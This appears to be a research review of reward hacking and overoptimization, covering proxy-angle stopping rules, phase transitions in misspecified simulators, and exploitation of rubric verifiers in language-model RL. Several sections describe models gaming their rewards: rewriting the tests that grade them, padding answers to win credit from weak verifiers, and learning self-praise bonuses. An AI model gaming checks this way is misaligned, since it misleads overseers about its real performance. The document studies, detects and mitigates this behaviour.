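|---|---|---|---|
| Interior, due north | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| First wall, 30° west | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Second wall, 60° west | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.94 |

If the true reward points east, it starts to fall when the policy reaches the second wall, but if it points west, it rises all the way to the top. The proxy reward rises by the same amount in both cases, so someone watching only the proxy can't tell which case they are in.

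### A stopping criterion with one premise

What a developer can do is stop before any plausible true reward falls. Let α be the angle between the policy's current movement and the proxy, and suppose the true reward is at most θ from the proxy. The movement is then at most α + θ from the true reward, which cannot fall while that sum is 90° or less. Since the proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos α, the criterion is to stop before the first step for which:

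(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved in occupancy) < sin θ × (length of the projected proxy)

In the polygon, the policy may follow the first wall because the proxy gains 0.87 per unit there, which is more than sin 40° (0.64). It must stop at the corner before the second wall, where the proxy would gain only 0.50 per unit.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that, under steepest ascent, the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. Once the stopping criterion is met, it therefore stays met, and the stopping point has the highest guaranteed true reward on the path. An optimizer without this property might stop at a point with a lower guarantee, but it would still avoid a fall in true reward.

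The result depends mainly on the bound θ. If the developer had assumed 20° in the polygon, the threshold would have been 0.34 and the policy would have climbed the second wall. In general, a bound that is too small can leave the policy as badly off as training without early stopping. The criterion is unusual as a stopping signal because it uses only the proxy during training, so everything the developer knows about the true reward has to go into θ beforehand.

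### What the guarantee costs

To test the rule, the researchers generated grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees, and environments with random transitions between up to 512 states. In each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then increased the optimization pressure in stages, which moved the policy from nearly random towards the best one for the proxy.

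The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. This counts any drop, however slight, and small drops were far more common than large ones. The share also depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards. People don't design rewards by drawing random numbers, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice. More generally, when the proxy was further from the true reward, the true reward peaked earlier and dropped more.

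With the stopping criterion, no experiment showed a drop. The price was lost true reward, on average between 10% and 44% depending on the environment. These are the figures for one of the two optimization methods, and the other gave similar ones:

| Environment | Mean loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids, random rewards | 29% | 21% |
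| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

With random transitions, the rule usually cost almost nothing and occasionally cost nearly everything. Losses were smaller when the angle was small.

These losses are large for protection against a drop that occurred in one experiment in five. Where the true reward would never have dropped, stopping early can only reduce the final reward. Even among the experiments with a drop, a line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to the results implies that stopping broke even only when the drop was about a fifth of the full range of true reward. The points scatter widely around that line, but it is consistent with the researchers' advice to use the method where avoiding a drop matters more than good performance.

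### Where a bound on the angle could come from

The researchers chose both rewards in their experiments, so they could calculate the angle between them. A developer can't do this, so Karwowski and colleagues suggest either estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward or measuring it directly with an expensive evaluation such as expert judgement.

Both face a difficulty that John Wentworth raised in the discussion of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers' online post about the work. He argued that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, maximizing it loses at most 2ε of true value: up to ε from overrating the chosen option and up to ε from underrating the best one. The damage comes when the proxy stops being even roughly right. His example was a British bounty on dead snakes,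 which tracked the goal until people began to farm snakes.

One of the researchers replied that their angle θ gives equal weight to every combination of state and action, including those the current policy never reaches. By that measure, the bounty was far from the true goal from the start and only looked close before anyone farmed snakes. I find no flaw in this defence of the theorem, but it makes θ harder to obtain. A developer who compares the proxy with expert judgements on the current policy's behaviour misses the combinations that policy never reaches, which also count towards θ.

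Another commenter guessed that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. In a video game where the proxy rewards moving right, a policy that starts to move right falls into more pits than one that presses buttons at random, so a reward for falling into pits at first rises along with the proxy. If the rule had to protect that reward too, it would stop training before the policy learned to jump. Someone pointed out in reply that a bound on the angle excludes rewards so opposed to the proxy. Whether the rule is useful therefore depends on a tight bound, and two unrelated rewards in a large environment are typically close to 90° apart.

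Karwowski and colleagues also describe using a resource-intensive evaluation in stages. Training runs until the stopping criterion is met, the evaluation then supplies a better proxy with a smaller bound, and training resumes. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward if the bound shrinks to zero. However, the evaluation would no longer be a held-out check, because its results would shape the reward.

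Their other alternative drops the stopping rule and trains for the worst case. Among all true rewards within θ of the proxy, it takes the one under which the policy does worst and maximizes that. For a proxy of length one, this amounts to maximizing:

(occupancy along the proxy) − tan θ × (occupancy at right angles to it)

With a bound of 40°, tan θ is 0.84, so each further unit of sideways movement must come with at least 0.84 units of movement along the proxy. This method searches all policies instead of one path, and it has no false peaks where an optimizer could get stuck. It still requires a value for θ, and the researchers tested only the stopping rule.

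Both methods also need occupancy measures, which take a lot of computation to estimate in large environments. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) approximates the worst-case approach by training a discriminator, a model that learns to tell two sources of data apart, to estimate occupancy ratios. It then builds the worst-case reward from those estimates, so the guarantee depends on their accuracy.

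### Agents that change abruptly

In the geometric account, training is a path with a few bends. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when the agent becomes more capable. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulators and trained neural networks on each, varying parameter counts by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward in larger models |
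|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Abrupt fall |
| COVID policy | Underweights health | No fall |
| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Abrupt fall |
| Atari game Riverraid | Underweights smooth movement | No fall |
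| Atari game Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No fall |
| Insulin dosing | Measures health risk instead of cost | Fall, but not abrupt |

The clearest case used average speed as the proxy reward. Small networks controlled a few cars on a slip road and learned to merge them onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars and never merged. The many cars on the highway then drove faster, which raised the average speed. But the passengers on the slip road were stuck, so the average commute grew much longer. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour, with a sharp drop in true reward, a *phase transition*.

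Some falls in the table are less clearly failures, because they came from trade-offs that some developers would accept. In the insulin simulator, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk by giving more insulin, but the true reward fell because the researchers defined it as expected cost. The COVID agent that ignored politics kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early, but its true reward fell because early restrictions are unpopular.

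Longer training could also reduce the true reward. The Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were simply bad. Across 30 simulated episodes per model, proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including several where the true reward fell. The correlation was lower in trained agents than in agents from the first 1% of training, but still high. A developer who inferred a small angle from this correlation would have set θ too low.

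### What a sudden drop does to a stopping rule

Suppose a held-out score is 0.80 and each reading has an error of about 0.02. If the score falls by 0.01 per reading, a rule that waits for three bad readings acts after a loss of 0.03, and its main problem is telling the decline from noise. If the score drops to 0.50 between two readings, the drop is easy to tell from noise, but the full loss has happened by the time a reading shows it. A rule that waits for a steady decline might also never stop the run, because the readings could be 0.80, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, which include only one decline. A rule that compares each reading with the best so far would still stop it.

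In a simulator, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and lose only computing time. If the policy is already controlling real traffic, the losses go beyond computing time. The drop is a bigger problem for forecasting than for returning to a checkpoint, because it can't be predicted from a trend that is still rising.

The phase transitions also occurred between separately trained networks of different sizes, not within one run. This makes them more direct evidence against assuming that a small model's result will hold for a larger one than against early stopping. A team that trained a small traffic network with average speed as the reward would have seen it merge properly and had no reason to expect the larger one to stop instead of merging.

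### Detecting a fall without seeing the true reward

Because the true reward may be unavailable in traffic control or public health, Pan and colleagues created a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector is given a trusted policy, which people have verified as acceptable but not excellent, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and excluded the ambiguous ones, leaving 74 policies in five groups.

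The three baseline detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would have in the same situation. They measure the difference with either the Jensen–Shannon or the Hellinger distance. Two detectors average the distance over the episode, and the third takes its range.

The first number in each cell below is the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. The number in brackets is the best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that are flagged. The last column is the F1 score for flagging every policy, calculated from the counts.

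| Group | Problematic | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% (0.824) | 81.0% (0.824) | 76.2% (0.824) | 0.824 |
| Merging, partial measurement | 9 of 16 | 74.6% (0.818) | 74.6% (0.818) | 57.1% (0.720) | 0.720 |
| Merging, speed for commute | 7 of 23 | 52.7% (0.583) | 55.4% (0.646) | 71.4% (0.842) | 0.467 |
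| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% (0.900) | 88.9% (0.900) | 74.1% (0.857) | 0.857 |
| COVID, no political cost | 6 of 13 | 45.2% (0.706) | 59.5% (0.750) | 88.1% (0.923) | 0.632 |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one group. The averages did better in three groups and the range did better in the other two, but a developer would not know in advance which kind of flaw the proxy has. Five of the fifteen F1 scores are no better than flagging everything. The groups are also so small that one policy can change a score substantially. The first contains only three acceptable policies.

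A more basic weakness of using distance from a trusted policy as a signal is that a policy can differ because it is better. Pan and colleagues suggest that a good detector could eventually be added to the training objective, but they warn that the policy would then be optimized against it, so the detector would have to withstand exploitation.

### Abruptness in language models

The scaling laws for language models describe smooth curves, but they average over many prompts and measure general quality. Later experiments that count a specific hack show faster changes. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit the proxy through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers first fine-tuned other models on data containing some examples of hacking. These models began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero and learned the exploit within 100 steps, and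 in two of them the rate peaked at 80% to 90%.

A pause in reward hacking is weak evidence that a run in a small simulated environment is safe. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two models on programming problems in an environment where they could rewrite the tests that graded them. For about ten steps the models tried this and failed. They then went back to honest attempts until around step 25, when they returned to rewriting the tests and succeeded. To a developer checking at step 20, the problem would have appeared to be going away. Both models showed this pattern with five random seeds.

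The right time to stop is also hard to predict from earlier runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which half of the outputs were hacks. A higher hacking rate before training did not necessarily mean an earlier onset, and onset varied between runs with identical settings. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict that of five more with the same settings, the average error was 23.5%.

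Their simulator did better, with an error of 11.3%. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict runs of one with 4 billion. Similar predictions from small models to large ones failed in the traffic simulator. The two results are compatible because their simulator starts from samples of the larger model's behaviour before training and tracks a hack that the researchers already know how to detect, whereas the small traffic networks showed no sign of the behaviour that appeared in the larger ones.

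Some warning may also be available within a run. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) counts an output as a hack if its proxy reward is at least 0.8 and its true reward is below 0.1. A score obtained by probing the model directly at each checkpoint rose about 40 steps before the hacking rate did. The score also predicted later hacking among checkpoints with similar current hacking rates. A developer who checks every 20 steps, as in the medical run, would have about two readings in which to act.

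## A panel of judges held out from rubric-based training

In a small simulator, the true reward can be computed at any moment, but nobody can compute the quality of a medical answer. For such open-ended tasks, many developers use rubric rewards like the one Yang and colleagues trained on. A language model, called the verifier, checks the answer against written criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. Some rubrics also contain penalty criteria, where an answer earns the weight by avoiding a fault.

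Such a reward can fail because the verifier gives credit for things the answer doesn't contain, or because the rubric omits something that matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures using judges that had no influence on training. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

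### Two verifiers and a panel

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, in four runs with identical settings. Two runs used medical questions and two used science questions. In each domain, one run took its reward from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak verifier, and the other from GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive one.

The held-out panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each from a different developer. Every 25 training steps, the panel graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. It used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the verifier, so a gap between the two scores can only come from how the panel and the verifier apply the criteria.

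The panel is also a set of language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 criterion verdicts per domain. Panel members had F1 scores, averaged over met and unmet criteria, between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel. So in the runs with the strong verifier, the panel's main advantage was that the policy had not been optimizing against it. The experts had graded answers from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison does not show how accurate any of these judges is on answers shaped by training.

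### The exploitation rate

The gap between the two scores mixes errors the verifier would have made anyway with errors that training has taught the policy to exploit. To get closer to the second kind, the researchers looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the verifier marks as met now but marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

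exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three judges reject) / (weight of all new credits)

Here is an invented rubric for a question about a twisted ankle:

| Criterion | Weight | Verifier, step 100 | Verifier, step 125 | Judges marking it met, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to get an X-ray | 5 | Met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Gives a maximum painkiller dose | 4 | Unmet | Met | 3 of 3 |
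| Asks whether the person can stand | 3 | Unmet | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Names two signs of a fracture | 3 | Unmet | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Recommends raising the foot | 2 | Unmet | Met | 1 of 3 |

The verifier's reward rises from 5/17 to 17/17. The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12. All three judges reject criteria that make up 6 of that 12, so the exploitation rate is 50%. The last criterion, with a weight of 2, doesn't count as exploited because one judge accepted it. A majority rule would count it and give 8/12, or 67%, so requiring unanimity makes the estimate more cautious.

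The two verifiers gave very different results:

| Run | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | 82.9% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | 75.8% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong verifier | 92.1% | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 92.1% | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

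Larger policies did not solve the problem. When the researchers repeated the weak medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although these models earned higher panel scores.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy hasn't learned new ways to exploit the verifier. A noisy verifier changes some verdicts by chance, and once the answers stop improving, credits given by chance make up a larger share of the new credits. The scores are better evidence of harm. In the weak medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to about 0.379, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the verifier's reward kept rising.

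HealthBench, graded by a fourth model on 1,000 prompts, showed the same pattern. Under the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues report this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but it is about 19% when calculated from the scores they list. Under the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The decline under the weak verifier is modest, and each setting had only one training run.

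### What the verifiers got wrong

The researchers used a language model to sort 53,447 cases of credit wrongly given by the verifier, according to cause. In 36%, the verifier accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as one item when the criterion asked for two. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim.

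The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same, so a better verifier seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. The panel's judges may make some of these mistakes too, and their unanimous rejections can't reveal an error they share with the verifier.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested one of these errors directly. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the intact answer. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, did so in 69.8%. When the researchers deleted general remarks instead and left the required content, the two models still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of such cases. Both judges therefore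 withdrew credit more often when the required content was missing, but they still gave it in most cases.

Rewarding a policy with such a judge does little to make it supply the content. Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with each of the two judges and graded it with a held-out panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In both runs the training reward rose while the panel's score declined, so the result does not depend on one choice of panel or policy.

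### A stopping signal without outside judges

Running three expensive models on every criterion at every checkpoint is often impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which compares the policy with itself. At each checkpoint, they show the policy a prompt together with its rubric and sample ten answers. They then measure how probable the same policy finds each answer with the rubric and without it:

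Δ = average over answers of [ln P(answer | prompt) − ln P(answer | prompt and rubric)] / (number of tokens)

A token is a word or part of a word. If an answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, Δ is −0.3. As Δ rises towards zero, the policy behaves more as if it had seen the rubric even when it hasn't. A verifier's mistakes can't affect Δ, because no verifier grades the answers.

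In each of the four runs, Δ tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. The verifier's reward peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before it in every run, so with the weak verifier it gave no signal to stop training early. In the comparison of policy sizes, Δ and the panel's reward both peaked at step 250 for the smallest model and step 200 for the middle one. For the largest, Δ peaked at step 325 and the panel's reward at step 400.

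The researchers also checked two ways Δ could mislead. It could rise because the answers written with the rubric were getting worse, but the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak medical run. Longer answers could also raise Δ, but answers grew most under the weak verifier, where Δ stalled.

Stopping at the right time improved panel reward only slightly in these runs. The checkpoint with the highest Δ scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the best checkpoint on panel reward, and the one chosen by the verifier's reward scored between 0.45 and 1.81 points below it. These figures come from looking back over finished runs, which is easier than deciding during training when to stop.

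The signal's larger weakness is that it measures progress towards the rubric. Under the strong verifier, both Δ and the panel's score kept improving until the end of training, so a developer watching either would have kept training. Other judgements of the same answers suggest that this would have been a mistake.

### The same judges without the rubric

For the medical run with the strong verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained model with the starting model on 500 prompts. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged the answers without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

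| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges and the answers were the same in both comparisons, so the reversal comes from the instructions. All three judges were independent of training, but when they used the training rubric they could not penalize anything it left out. Any held-out check that uses the reward's criteria has this limit, however accurate the judge is.

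The researchers classified 12,956 criteria from these rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. Over training, the share of presence criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of absence criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more incorrect claims.

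Many rubrics probably have this imbalance, because it is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. The conflict was less common on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. Among prompts where neither method gave a tie, the judges' majority preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric but the starting model when judging without it on 33%, compared with 70% for the training-style rubrics. This fits the explanation, but the two sets also differ in their prompts.

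The judges still had criteria when they worked without the rubric. They rated five named qualities, including conciseness, and the researchers instructed them to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions favour the starting model's shorter answers. The verdict may still be right, since a patient has good reason to want a short and accurate answer, but the 78.4% is partly a result of what the researchers asked for. The reversal shows that the two sets of criteria conflict, and deciding which is closer to what people want takes evidence from outside both.

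The stronger verifier reduced the decline. In GPT-5.4's ratings without the rubric, the overall decline in medicine was 2.26 points under the weak verifier and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it was 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Missing criteria or a bad sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even sharper reversal and disputes its cause. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with medical rubrics, using the small model Doubao-mini as the verifier. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set was specific to each example and resembled the training rubrics. The other, which the researchers kept out of training, contained criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

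The score on the first set of criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judge gave both scores, so the difference in criteria is enough to turn an apparent improvement into a loss. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

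The researchers blame the weighted sum more than the missing criteria. In a sum, points for easy advice can make up for a missed decision. A reminder to drink water may earn as much as a correct judgement of how urgent a case is, although the second is much harder for the model. To test this, they changed how the criteria combine and retrained:

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Example-specific criteria |
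|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Combining the same criteria differently recovered between a third and two fifths of the loss, averaged over three runs each. Shorter answers alone recovered almost none of it, so length isn't the main cause. How the criteria are combined clearly matters, but every trained model in the table still scores at least 17 points below the untrained one on the physicians' criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* acknowledges that no criterion in the medical rubrics forbids burying the key decision or recommending a needless test, so missing criteria are a plausible cause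 of much of the remaining loss.

Early stopping would have helped little here. In a repeat of the experiment, the physicians' score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8. Returning to the checkpoint with the highest score would have meant keeping a model close to the untrained one and losing nearly all the gains on the other criteria.

### How far to trust a judge without a rubric

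A judge without the training rubric can notice faults the rubric omits, but its verdict depends heavily on the judge and the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also had two models choose between trained and untrained answers without any rubric. These are the shares of comparisons in which each preferred the untrained model:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
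| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The two judges agree on the direction in medicine and writing but reach nearly opposite conclusions in science. A developer who had used only one of them would not have known that they disagreed.

Such a judge can also give higher scores for the habit that the policy has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created this situation. They took a normal rubric score as the clean reward and added 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as praising itself. The policy trained on the total while the researchers tracked the clean score separately. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478.

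One of these policies was trained on instruction-following tasks with a bonus for self-praise. It scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also prefers the learned style. In medical training, however, the same bonus lowered the Arena-Hard score from 10.6 to 8.5.

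Evidence from human experts is more favourable to direct comparison. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers graded answers to 30 legal tasks, both with expert-written rubrics and by choosing the better of two answers. The researchers had prompted a model to write answers at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. The lawyers' choices matched this order with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for their rubric scores. Choosing also took less than half the time. Language-model graders showed the same pattern.

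With only three levels, a few misjudged answers can change a rank correlation a lot. The difference was smaller for individual judgements, where 66.9% of comparisons and 54.2% of rubric judgements matched the intended order. The lawyers also weren't grading answers from a policy trained against either method. The study therefore supports using comparisons as a second check, but it doesn't show how well they remain accurate when a policy is trained against them.

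### Withholding criteria at random

These experiments use held-out judges to detect exploitation. Yang and colleagues tried to make exploitation less rewarding with Rubric Dropout, which removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. In their medical run without it, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 240 while the training judge's score kept rising.

The reward comes from the remaining criteria, of which there are always at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric at a given step, because otherwise an answer could win by drawing easier criteria.

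Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 4 points spread over four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion is removed half the time, both leads average 2 points, but the first disappears half the time and the second only one time in 16. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

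The slower decline that dropout brought in the medical runs also appeared in science:

| Training data | Criteria removed | Best held-out score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

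Removing about 60% of the medical criteria lowered the late average to 27.7%, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered what matters in an answer. Even with 50% removed, the science score ended 16.4 points below its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout, so a developer would still need a held-out judge to choose the checkpoint.

The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice on medical data with half of the criteria removed, and its late averages were 26.2% and 23.1%. The run without dropout scored 23.2%, so only the first of the two runs showed a gain, of three points. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single pair of runs.

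Many rubrics contain near-copies of the same criterion, which weakens the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has an even chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and removing each group as a unit. This version had higher late scores at every model size in both subjects, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest difference came from the later pair of repeated runs on the 4-billion-parameter medical model, but in the earlier pair the version without groups was ahead by 1.1 points.

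The full rubric could not serve as an independent check because criteria were removed at random, not consistently held out. Each prompt came up only once or twice in 600 steps, so some of its criteria never entered the reward. But the selection changed every time, and the model was still rewarded for meeting similar criteria on other prompts. The training judge's score on the full rubric averaged between 97% and 98% late in every 8-billion-parameter medical run, including the one where the held-out score fell most.

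A developer could instead reserve a fixed part of every rubric and never train on it. But if one process wrote the whole rubric, the reserved part would probably have the same emphasis on what an answer should contain and lack the same penalties. Criteria from another source avoid this problem, but the medical run showed that they also need a different judge from the one used in training.

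## An automatic stopping rule and its error rates

In the rubric experiments, researchers identified the best checkpoints after the runs had finished. A company that trains models for many customers on shared hardware would rather end failing runs automatically, before they finish. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for doing so. At set points in training, the platform scores the model on a held-out measure such as a benchmark. After k declines in a row, where k is 2 for reinforcement learning, it ends the run, keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint and gives the processors to other jobs.

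The rule compares each score with the one just before it and resets the count to zero whenever the score isn't lower. Like any rule that waits for a steady decline, it can miss a decline interrupted by small rises. For example, it would never stop a run with scores of 0.70, 0.66, 0.67, 0.63 and 0.64.

Zhang and colleagues first tried giving declining jobs a lower priority instead of ending them. Those jobs stayed in the queue, and the average job took more than twice as long to finish as under an ordinary scheduler.

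### Results from a simulator

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulator that generates score curves from formulas, without training any models. The simulation had 200 jobs sharing 64 processors. About 80% of the jobs used reinforcement learning, and the rest used other kinds of fine-tuning. In 60% of the reinforcement learning jobs, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell by 0.1 to 0.3. In the other 40%, which the researchers call healthy, the score rose until the end. The simulator produced a reading after every 15% of training and added random noise to each one.

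In the table, precision is the share of stopped jobs that were overoptimizing, and recall is the share of overoptimizing jobs that the rule stopped. False positives are the share of jobs that were not overoptimizing but that the rule stopped anyway. Wasted computing is the share of processor time that jobs used after their scores peaked.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False positives | Wasted computing |
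|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | – | 0% | 0% | 34.5% |
| Stop at 50% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 14.9% |
| Stop at 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 19.5% |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 32.4% |
| Stop after two declines in held-out score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 26.9% |

The fixed-progress rules waste the least computing because they stop every reinforcement learning job, including all the healthy ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the 64.5% as the false-positive rate among healthy reinforcement learning jobs, but that rate must be 100% for a rule that stops all of them. The figure makes sense if the denominator also includes the other fine-tuning jobs, which these rules do not stop. If so, EvalStop stopped about 2.3% of the healthy reinforcement learning jobs, which is still low.

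The training-loss rule performed poorly because of the simulator's design, which gives healthy and overoptimizing jobs the same kind of loss curve.

EvalStop cut wasted computing by 22%, from 34.5% to 26.9%. The saving is modest because the rule stops runs late. If a score peaks at 65% of training, the two declines appear at the 75% and 90% readings, when little of the run is left. Taking readings after every 5% of training lowered the waste to 17.6%. At the original spacing, the rule stopped 93 jobs when it required two declines (k = 2), 57 with k = 3 and only 2 with k = 4, because few runs had four readings left after the peak.

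Raising the standard deviation of the noise in the readings from 0.05 to 0.12 also lowered precision from 91% to 81% and recall from 89% to 70%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of curve are idealized, and they say the main missing test is a replay on records of real training runs. A different alarm has a little evidence from real training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers more often than those of a model trained without early stopping or those of a model trained with a KL penalty. But win rates don't show how often such a detector would stop a healthy run.

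### False alarms when the score is flat

Another limit of the simulator is that its healthy scores always rise, while many real scores level off. Suppose the true score is constant and each reading adds independent noise. Three readings can come in 3! = 6 equally likely orders, and only one of them, highest to lowest, gives two declines in a row, so the chance is 1/6. In general, a given window of k + 1 readings has a 1/(k + 1)! chance of showing k declines in a row.

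Scoring more prompts at each checkpoint won't reduce this chance, because it doesn't depend on the size of the noise. The calculation does assume that the noise is independent. If the score drifts instead, with each change equally likely to be up or down regardless of the last one, the chance of two declines in a row is 1/4.

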